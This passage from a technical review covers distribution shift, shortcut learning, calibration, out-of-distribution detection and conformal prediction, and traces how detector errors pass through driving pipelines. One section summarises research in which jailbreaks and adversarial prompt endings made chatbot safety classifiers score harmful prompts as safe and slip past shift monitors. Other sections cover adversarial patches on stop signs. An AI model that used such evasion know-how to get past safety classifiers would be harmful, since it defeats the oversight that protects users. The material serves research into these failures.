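A standard test is Waterbirds, a partly artificial dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports that ordinary training gave 57.3% accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, even though such models have high average accuracy. The network handles typical training pictures with a common rule and more or less memorises the exceptions, so a fixed disturbance of the input changes its answer far more often on the exceptions. Kumar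 used this difference to identify the exceptions and rebalance the training set, which raised the worst-group accuracy to 80.8%. With correct group labels for every picture, it reached 85.8%.

Ordinary testing can favour a model that relies on a shortcut. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with *invariant risk minimisation*, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same across several training environments. The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut in three text datasets. On held-out data from the training distribution, ordinary training scored higher in all nine combinations, by 2.2 to 11.7 percentage points. When they inverted the shortcut so that it pointed to the wrong label, invariant risk minimisation scored higher in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. A developer who chose by the usual validation score would therefore have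 picked the more fragile model every time. An inverted shortcut is harsher than most shifts in practice, where the shortcut may only weaken.

### Underspecification

Training and testing may also fail to determine which of several rules a model learns. Models that score equally well on the available data can behave differently on other inputs. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem *underspecification*.

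Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images used to test whether a model can recognise tumours in slides from a hospital it has not seen, where staining and imaging differ. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many networks on it in *Accuracy on the Line*. Networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The spread remained after they averaged each design's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the spread considerably but did not remove it.

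Shortcuts and underspecification often occur together. If grass and the shape of the animal both predict "cow" perfectly in the training data, no test on similar data, however large, can show which one a model uses. A few images of cows on beaches might.

### The repeated ImageNet test and accuracy on the line

Around 2020, several experiments suggested that degradation was much more regular than this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Models did noticeably worse on the new pictures, but their ranking hardly changed.

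Miller and colleagues then examined more than 3,000 models on a range of shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on the shifted one, after a *probit* transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the models fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern the researchers called *accuracy on the line*. For the repeated ImageNet test, a line through 219 models accounted for 99.6% of the variation between them (R² = 0.996).

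Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted such a line to 50 ImageNet models:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = 0.946 × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − 0.309

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. For a model with 76% accuracy on the original test, Φ⁻¹ is 0.706, the right-hand side is 0.359, and the new accuracy is about 64%. A model with 90% drops to about 82%. Better models therefore lose fewer points, but they still lose some.

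The pattern also appeared in parts of WILDS, a 2021 collection of shifts taken from real applications. In one WILDS task, models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 classify images from 2016 to 2018. Miller and colleagues scored 162 models by their worst geographical region and got an R² of 0.984. For animal photographs from camera traps at new locations, R² was 0.881 among models pretrained on ImageNet but 0.536 among those trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. Older methods such as nearest-neighbour classification fell on the same line as neural networks.

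Miller and colleagues reported exceptions to this pattern from the start, including Camelyon17 and images with added Gaussian noise. If the pattern held everywhere, developers could choose the model with the best ordinary test score, but they would still need labelled examples from the new conditions to find the line.

### Averages that hide the opposite trend

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) question whether the lines show that shortcuts are rare. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that most popular benchmarks don't properly test for shortcuts. A shift reveals a shortcut only if it changes the shortcut's relation to the label in a harmful way. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, a model that relies on grass will do well on both sets. The researchers recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic,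 that break existing correlations.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for hidden failures. Their algorithm selects unfamiliar examples on which models' accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with their accuracy on familiar data. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. Models that did better on familiar X-rays therefore tended to do worse on the subset. Patients with certain conditions around the lungs were more common in that subset.

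The researchers selected examples with one group of models and measured the correlation on another, to avoid finding a negative correlation only because they had searched for one. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had only a weak one, so the selected images are not just the hard ones. The largest subset with a negative correlation ranged from 6% of a dataset of drawings and photographs to about three quarters of the X-rays.

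Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average performance could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of the new data. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Those percentages refer to subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or below, which is a tendency across models and doesn't necessarily mean the best model ranks last. The subsets also don't predict where a hospital will use the model. They do show that average performance on the new data is a poor guide to performance for particular patients within it.

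### Large pretrained models

Large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to a task generally lose less accuracy under shift than models trained from scratch, according to earlier evidence summarised in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024). Much of this advantage may arise because the pretraining data already included the "new" conditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this with CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions. The researchers filtered a web-scale image collection into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings. When CLIP was trained on only one of these sets, its ability to generalise to the other fell to roughly the level of models trained on ImageNet.

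*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take images and text on more and more examples where a shortcut gives the wrong answer. Their accuracy rose on such examples and fell on ordinary ones, which suggests that the models had been relying on shortcuts to get some of the ordinary ones right.

Loza and colleagues found that all nine of their pretrained table models degraded under shift, with ROC-AUC mostly falling by 0.003 to 0.060, although a few combinations of model and dataset improved slightly. The models pretrained on real tables scored highest in new conditions, but only because they started higher, and their average drop was no smaller. The researchers did not test two of the models on the largest dataset because doing so required too much computation.

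Language models also degrade when their prompts come from a different source. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tests three open models that were fine-tuned on real prompts from one period, user group or place and then given prompts from another. Another language model judged whether their answers were better than those of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test setting. Across 192 settings, the models trained elsewhere lost 73% of comparisons on average, and 88% when the user group changed.

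The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, although the paper's abstract calls it a performance drop. Two equally good models would each lose about 50% if there were no ties. The figure shows that training on the right users helps, but it does not measure how much worse the losing answers were. The base models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in the largest systems.

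### Predicting degradation without labels

Operators usually have plenty of inputs from the new conditions but few correct labels for them. It would be very useful to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. (Recognising a single unfamiliar input is a separate problem.)

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method can estimate a model's accuracy from unlabeled data under every kind of shift. Suppose a hospital adopts a stricter definition of a disease. The scans and the model's outputs stay the same, but its accuracy changes. A method that uses only scans and outputs must give the same estimate under both definitions, so it is wrong about at least one. Every method therefore has to assume something about the shift.

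**Average confidence.** A classifier usually gives a probability for its answer. If these probabilities are *calibrated*, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the average confidence equals the accuracy. Using this average to predict accuracy in new conditions assumes that the probabilities stay calibrated. They often do not, because networks tend to stay confident when they are wrong. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data* proposes a more careful version, average thresholded confidence. If a model gets 80% of labelled familiar examples right, the method sets a confidence threshold that 80% of those examples exceed. If only 65% of the new examples exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 65%. This method does not need calibrated probabilities, but it needs the same threshold to work in the new conditions.

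Baek and colleagues measured how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer, which requires no labels. When models' accuracies on familiar and new data fall along a line, their rates of agreement tend to do so too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Researchers can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data. On the repeated ImageNet test, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 on a probit scale, which predicts that a model with 76% accuracy will drop to 66%. The line fitted to real accuracies predicts 64%. Across the shifts where the pattern held, the average error of their estimates was 2% or less.

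The method can be partly checked, because when agreement fits a line poorly, accuracy probably does too. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.226 for agreement and 0.263 for accuracy. However, the slopes matched only for neural networks, and nobody has fully explained why they match.

Estimating accuracy from agreement between models also requires the models to make independent mistakes. Two models that rely on the same shortcut agree even when both are wrong. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model are especially likely to do this because they start from the same parameters. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models* found that the copies became diverse enough only when each began with a different random final layer. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the estimates then had an average relative error of 14.64%, compared with 37.01% when only the order of the training data varied.

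Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured whether each method ranked the models correctly, with 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for no relation and −1 for a reversed one. Some of their results:

| Dataset and shift | Thresholded confidence | Change in average confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.951 | 0.884 | 0.991 |
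| ImageNet, repeated test set | 0.993 | 0.958 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.964 | 0.172 | 0.859 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.296 | −0.506 | −0.637 |
| CelebA, blond men | 0.392 | 0.369 | 0.162 |
| CheXpert X-rays, ill women | 0.052 | −0.752 | −0.530 |

The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most, and worst on subgroups for which a shortcut fails. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models confidently classify blond men as not blond. The methods worked reasonably well when Yu and colleagues split another dataset into groups without strong shortcuts, so shortcuts are the likely cause of the poor results. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the failures that ordinary testing already misses. Even a good ranking does not guarantee a good estimate of any one model's accuracy.

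*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that such methods are weak because all their evidence comes from the model under evaluation. It adds a large pretrained model as an outside reference. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but it can still fail when both rely on the same shortcut.

**Training dynamics.** In an October 2026 preprint, *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) tries to predict degradation before any data from the new conditions arrive. Monin trained small networks to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a coloured pixel in the corner that indicated the correct group. In many runs, accuracy on digits without the pixel stayed close to accuracy on digits with it for a while and then fell behind. A simple statistical model used nine quantities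 from the previous 100 training steps, such as the loss, the confidence and the size of the parameter updates, to predict whether a lasting gap of more than 5 percentage points would open within the next 200 steps.

The detector was right 74% of the time on runs it had not seen, in a test where guessing scores 50%. Predictions based only on how long training had run were no better than guessing. On runs that never degraded, the detector raised a false warning in about 3% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 58% on a network of a different design. On that network, a version that used only confidence and related output statistics scored 65%, while one that used only parameters and gradients scored 38%, which is worse than guessing.

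These results show that a warning signal can exist, but the method is far from usable as an alarm. The shortcut was perfect and known in advance, the networks were tiny, and Monin excluded runs that degraded too early. The predictor needs no data from the new conditions when it runs, but Monin needed clean digits to identify the degrading runs used to train it. An operator who does not know which shift is coming cannot prepare such examples.

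Labelling a small random sample from the new conditions is often the better choice, and it requires no assumption about the type of shift. With 400 labelled inputs and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 2 percentage points. But a subgroup that makes up 5% of the sample contributes only 20 inputs, so at the same accuracy its standard error is about 9 points.

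## Why a component often fails without signalling it

While a car is driving, its software has no correct labels to check the detector's answers against, so the planner can assess an answer only by the signals that come with it. Most classifiers give a *confidence score*, a number between 0 and 1 for the chosen answer. Some also give an *uncertainty estimate*, often based on how much several models' outputs differ for the same input. Engineers can also add a separate monitor that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. A *silent failure* is an error that none of these signals reveals.

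A missing warning can matter as much as the error itself. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's "FSD" driver-assistance system. The investigation covers an estimated 2.4 million vehicles and concerns the software that should recognise when poor visibility has degraded the system and warn the driver. The agency lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and has upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

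### Confidence and calibration

A classifier usually computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

A classifier's confidence is the largest of the probabilities it assigns to the classes in its training data. These probabilities sum to 1, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives a photograph of an airplane and computes raw scores of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The softmax function converts these scores into 98% confidence that the airplane is a dog.

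In a calibrated model, confidence matches accuracy at every level:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

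If a model gives 600 answers with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and 400 answers with 70% confidence and gets 60% right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even if its confidence scores are useless for finding errors. For example, a model that reports 80% confidence for every answer and is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

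The simplest repair is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the model's raw scores by one number, chosen to fit held-out labelled data. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers.

### Calibration under shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), the standard early study of calibration under shift, applied 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. Calibration worsened with stronger distortion under every method tested. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.127 across the distorted test sets, and at least 0.288 on the worst quarter of them. Temperature scaling, fitted to undistorted pictures, lowered these figures to 0.049 and 0.180, and averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks lowered them to 0.037 and 0.110. On a dataset of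 advertising clicks, however, temperature scaling raised the median ECE slightly, from 0.097 to 0.113.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones and found that the recent ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094. Distorting the pictures lowered both the accuracy and the ECE of the recent models. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, so it cancelled some of the initial underconfidence.

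Recalibration can undo this fortunate cancellation. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE on ordinary pictures to 0.016. But for EVA, another recent model, it raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest. The advantage also disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned models on images of skin lesions. For every design, calibration error then rose along with classification error. The researchers attribute the good ImageNet results to pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures.

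Image models can remain confident when cloud makes most of their answers about satellite pictures wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, half of them pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures. On clean pictures from two colour-image datasets, those eight had an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.023, almost the same as the 0.024 for models pretrained on everyday photographs. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, ECE rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial group and 0.25 for the everyday-photograph group. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule meant to withhold low-confidence answers let nearly all answers through. A different method of estimating uncertainty roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean pictures.

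The threshold can fail along with the score. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a small classifier that reads the internal state of a video-language model to judge whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The classifier's expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.14 in three familiar evaluations and 0.81 on an external benchmark. With the old threshold, 13.8% of its judgements on that benchmark were right. A new threshold raised this to 86.8%, but choosing it required labels from the benchmark. The two figures add up to almost 100%, as they would if one threshold judged nearly every video sufficient and the other judged nearly every video insufficient. The higher figure may therefore be due largely to one judgement being right for most of the videos.

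### How detectors score unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector reduces each input to one number and compares it with a threshold. Many detectors simply use the classifier's confidence and treat a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Others use the network's *features*, the list of numbers e(x) that it computes just before the raw class scores. A common version calculates the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and measures how far the new input lies from the nearest average:

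distance(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ describes how features vary within a class, so a deviation counts more in a direction where the training examples vary little.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a model's confidence nor its feature distance measures whether an input comes from a different distribution, because training rewards only features that separate the known classes. Low confidence means that the model cannot decide between the labels it has, and a large distance means that the input's features are unusual. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, so it never needed a feature that separates dogs from cats. When they then showed it dogs, a random dog had a larger distance than a random image from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time,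 where guessing would give 50%.

Confidence was also a poor way to detect unfamiliar images. Across 14 ImageNet models, confidence thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass also let through more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. ImageNet pictures that show several objects received low confidence because more than one label fits, even though they come from the training distribution.

The obvious remedies also have limits:

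- **An extra class for "anything else"** works only if its examples resemble what arrives later. A network that learned "keyboard" and "porcupine", with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
- **Training for low confidence on foreign examples** improved most detection scores, but cost over 10% in accuracy on distorted versions of familiar classes.
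- **Ensembles and similar methods** measure uncertainty about the model's parameters. This shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although unfamiliar inputs do not become any rarer.
- **A model of the input distribution** gives P(x), whereas detection depends on how much likelier x is under some other distribution. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a curve of the same width centred on 2. The values 1.5 and −1.5 are equally probable under the familiar curve. But 1.5 is 2.7 times likelier under the unfamiliar curve, and −1.5 is about 150 times less likely.

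Larger models improve the detection of unfamiliar images only slowly. Li and colleagues estimated the best possible result by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier fell more than 5% short of perfect separation on a hard set. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features.

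### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

For the stop-sign car, whether the detector's answer is wrong matters more than whether the frame is unfamiliar, and the two often differ. A detector may correctly report a snow-covered sign unlike any in its training data, yet miss an ordinary sign on a clear day. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) therefore propose judging monitors by how well they reject incorrect predictions, a task they call *out-of-model-scope detection*. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and points out that a classifier usually misclassifies some of its own training examples.

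A monitor can get a perfect score on a benchmark for out-of-distribution detection and still miss many of a detector's errors and flag many of its correct answers. Suppose a car records 900 familiar frames, of which the detector gets 3% wrong, and 100 unfamiliar frames, of which it gets 30% wrong. The detector therefore makes 27 errors on familiar frames and 30 on unfamiliar ones. A monitor that flags every unfamiliar frame and no familiar ones misses 27 of the 57 errors, and 70 of its 100 alarms are for frames the detector got right.

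Guérin and colleagues found in experiments that very good scores of this kind can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that is best at catching errors. The distinction between unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers also weakens Li and colleagues' criticism of confidence scores. Low confidence on a picture of several objects is a false alarm if the aim is to find unfamiliar inputs, but it may be a sensible warning if the aim is to find wrong answers. For objects of a new class the two aims coincide, because every answer the model can give is wrong.

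### Limits on learning to detect

Better scoring methods may help, but there are mathematical limits on what any method can learn from familiar examples alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) consider a detector that either assigns an input to a known class or rejects it. If a share α of the inputs in use is unfamiliar, its overall error is

R_α = (1 − α) × R_in + α × R_out

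where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the rate at which it fails to reject unfamiliar ones. Detection is *learnable* if some training method gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable R_α, given enough familiar examples, for every pair of distributions under consideration. Nobody knows α in advance, so the method has to work for all values of it.

They prove that this requires

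lowest R_α = (1 − α) × (lowest R_in) + α × (lowest R_out)

In effect, one rule must do as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. This fails when the two distributions overlap. If some dusk scenes occur in both, for example, accepting them causes errors on the unfamiliar inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on the familiar ones. The better choice depends on α and the unfamiliar distribution, but the training data contain no information about either. Therefore, if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that can do more than accept everything or reject everything.

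Detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions do not overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this in a second impossibility result, which applies to many model families of limited complexity. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a guarantee that holds for unlimited data is of little practical use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to the ranking scores that most benchmarks use, and advises against expecting one detector to work everywhere.

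Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distribution. Detection remains impossible in general, even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. It becomes learnable if a gap of known size τ separates the two, because a detector can then accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and reject the rest. Finding a distance measure that produces such a gap is difficult, and pixel-by-pixel comparison does not work for photographs.

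These theorems rule out a universal detector. A detector for one known hazard, such as fog on the lens, can still work well.

### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%, instead of a single answer with a confidence score. The common version needs labelled examples that the model did not train on. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct class, so a high score means a bad prediction. With 99 examples, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that is 0.7, the set for a new input contains every class to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. A set with several classes, or none, is a signal to abstain.

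The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new example and the 99 old ones would be equally probable in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The model doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated, although a poor model produces large sets. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of input.

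Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. *Coverage*, the share of sets that contain the right answer, drops to 50% if fog raises the scores so that only half fall below the old threshold. The sets that miss the right answer may still look normal, each containing a single wrong answer. In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to restore coverage after a covariate shift by giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. This method requires accurate weights, which engineers usually have to estimate.

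### An alarm that does not restore coverage

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested both an alarm and this repair on four models that judge whether a chatbot prompt is harmful. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a changed source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to evade a chatbot's restrictions). The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample and raised an alarm when the largest gap between their cumulative distributions crossed a threshold.

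All 800 shifted streams eventually triggered an alarm. In 694 (86.8%), the alarm came after the change and a matching stream without a change triggered none. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts. But most of the new prompts were harmful and the old ones harmless, so the alarm may often have reflected more harmful traffic rather than a loss of accuracy. The monitor also failed when a warning would have been most useful. Leong collected 22 harmful prompts with computer-generated endings that made one classifier, DeBERTa, score them as safe. The monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack makes the scores look like those of harmless prompts.

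After an alarm, the system reweighted its conformal sets. The table gives changes in coverage, in percentage points, from a starting level of about 90%:

| Classifier | Paraphrases: lost | Regained | Jailbreaks: lost | Regained | Attack endings: lost | Regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 51.5 | 39.0 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 32.5 | 2.0 |
| Text-Moderation | 51.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
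| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 1.5 | 35.0 | 2.0 | 26.0 | 10.0 |
| ShieldGemma | 72.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 44.5 | 6.0 |

The repair failed mostly in estimating the weights. The system trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones, using between 768 and 4,096 internal features but only a few hundred prompts. With so many features, the classifier could separate the two groups perfectly for three of the four models. Every old prompt then looked completely unlike the new ones, so all of them received the same minimum weight, which amounts to no reweighting. Reducing the features to 32 raised coverage on jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not test this fix on the other shifts.

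The coverage figures also need caution. All the labelled examples used to set the threshold were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful, so the labels changed as well as the wording, and reweighting by input is not designed to correct for a change in labels. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. With two classes, a set that contains both "safe" and "harmful" always includes the right answer, so a system can regain coverage just by abstaining, or returning both labels, more often.

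Ordinary software can also hide a failure. Some of Leong's monitors were reasoning models, which generate hidden intermediate text before they answer. When the limit on output length was too tight, these models reached it before answering and returned nothing, and the surrounding code recorded a default score. With a limit of 16 tokens (short pieces of text), three such models gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts.

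### Wrong boxes in the right format

Some newer models provide no confidence score. A *vision-language model* can find an object from a written request and return the coordinates of a box around it, but the output has the same form whether the box is right or wrong. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, attacked five small models of this kind and six object detectors. With full access to each model, they optimised a square patch to stop it from detecting a person and digitally inserted the patch on the person's body. They counted a missed detection as a failure only if the model still found the person when a plain grey square was used instead.

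The researchers divided the failures into *omission* (no box), *substitution* (a box on the patch) and *displacement* (a box that matches neither the person nor the patch). They measured these on 331 images like those used to make the patches, and on 999 street images from Waymo vehicles. The table gives percentages of the images that count for each model, with substitution and displacement together as "wrong box":

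| Model | Similar images: no box | Wrong box | Street images: no box | Wrong box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 56.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 30.8 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 53.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 0.0 | 20.2 | 0.0 | 39.7 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny (detector) | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| YOLO11s (detector) | 72.8 | 5.5 | 81.5 | 4.6 |

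On the street images, InternVL3-2B failed less often overall, but most of its failures were now wrong boxes. The output format partly explains the pattern. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma begin each answer with a special token that opens a box, so an attack that suppresses the token removes the box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes coordinates as ordinary text, so the attack can only move the box.

The shift towards wrong boxes is clear for some models, but its size is uncertain. InternVL3-2B found only 27.6% of the people in the street images even without a patch, so its result rests on 305 images. A displaced box may still cover part of the person, since the researchers counted a box as displaced whenever its overlap with the correct one was below half of their combined area. They tested the patches only digitally, without printing or photographing them.

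Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones because later software can detect a missing box but not a misplaced one. This is true in their experiment, where every image contained exactly one person, but on a real road an empty result is also correct when nobody is there. A planner that receives no box for a stop sign cannot tell a missed sign from a road without one, unless a map, another sensor or an earlier frame shows that a sign should be there.

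## How an error passes through a processing pipeline

Each stage after the detector can absorb a missed stop sign, pass the error on or make it worse. Recent experiments suggest that the outcome depends mostly on how many misses come in a row and how far the car is from the stop line at the time. Earlier researchers assumed that errors pass on. Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems* that wrong conclusions caused by an attack "will propagate to later components" and may lead to fatal decisions.

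### How long a tracker keeps a lost sign

Many trackers start a *track*, a record of one object's estimated position and motion, once the detector has reported the object in H consecutive frames. They delete the track only after R consecutive misses. Wang and colleagues list H = 4 and R = 6 for Baidu's Apollo driving software, H = 3 and R = 5 for the open-source Autoware.AI, and H = 4 and R = 40 for a tracker from a research paper.

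Suppose that the detector misses the sign in each frame with probability p, whatever happened in the frames before. A given window of R frames then consists entirely of misses with probability p^R. For R = 40,

0.70⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0000006 and 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

so raising the miss rate from 70% to 98% makes an unbroken window of misses about 700,000 times as likely.

An approach to a sign contains many overlapping windows, so it is more useful to know how long a run of R misses takes to turn up. The average wait, in frames, is (1/p^R − 1) / (1 − p). At 20 frames per second this gives:

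| Miss rate | R = 5 | R = 6 | R = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17 frames (0.8 s) | 25 frames (1.3 s) | 5.2 million frames (3 days) |
| 98% | 5 frames (0.3 s) | 6 frames (0.3 s) | 62 frames (3.1 s) |

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that misses are independent, which is doubtful for video. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a detector that misses the sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose the chance of a miss is 98% after a miss but 4.7% after a detection. The overall miss rate is still 70%, but misses now come in runs that average 50 frames. The probability that the detector misses the sign in all 40 frames of a window is 0.7 × 0.98³⁹ ≈ 0.32, about 500,000 times the figure for independent misses, even though the component-level score is the same.

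Clustering can also help the car, because the tracker needs four detections in a row to start a track. If misses are independent and occur in 70% of frames, that takes 175 frames on average, or nearly nine seconds. A car at 30 mph covers about 117 metres in that time, so the tracker would often never start a track. In the clustered example, detections come in runs that average 21 frames, so the first run is usually long enough.

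Real misses also cluster by distance, because a printed pattern works only at some apparent sizes. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attached an adversarial patch to a real stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. At 20 km/h and 20 frames per second, a car spends about 14 frames between 8 and 4 metres. A tracker with R = 6 would lose the sign there, while one with R = 40 would probably keep it.

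### The point where braking has to begin

Losing the track prevents a stop only if the track is gone when the car reaches its braking distance from the sign. That distance is v²/(2a) for speed v and deceleration a. With hard braking at 6 m/s², it is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. If the tracker still has the sign at that point, the planner can order a stop and the brake controller can carry it out. Otherwise, the planner has no tracked sign to respond to, and a detection a few metres later is too late for the car to stop in time.

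The tracker's memory therefore sets how early the misses must begin. With R = 40, the tracker keeps the sign for two seconds after the last detection, and a car at 30 mph travels 27 metres in that time. For the tracker to drop the sign by the time the car is 15 metres away, the last detection has to be at least 42 metres from the sign, and the detector has to miss the sign in every frame after that. With R = 6, the last detection can be as close as 19 metres.

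### Stop-sign attacks that caused no violations

Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop-sign detectors could meet these conditions. For five combinations of attack and detector, they printed the altered signs and filmed them with a phone along a real road, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They measured the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames per rate. They then ran a simulated car with a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and controllers of types used in real vehicles, and made the simulator drop detections according to the measured rates.

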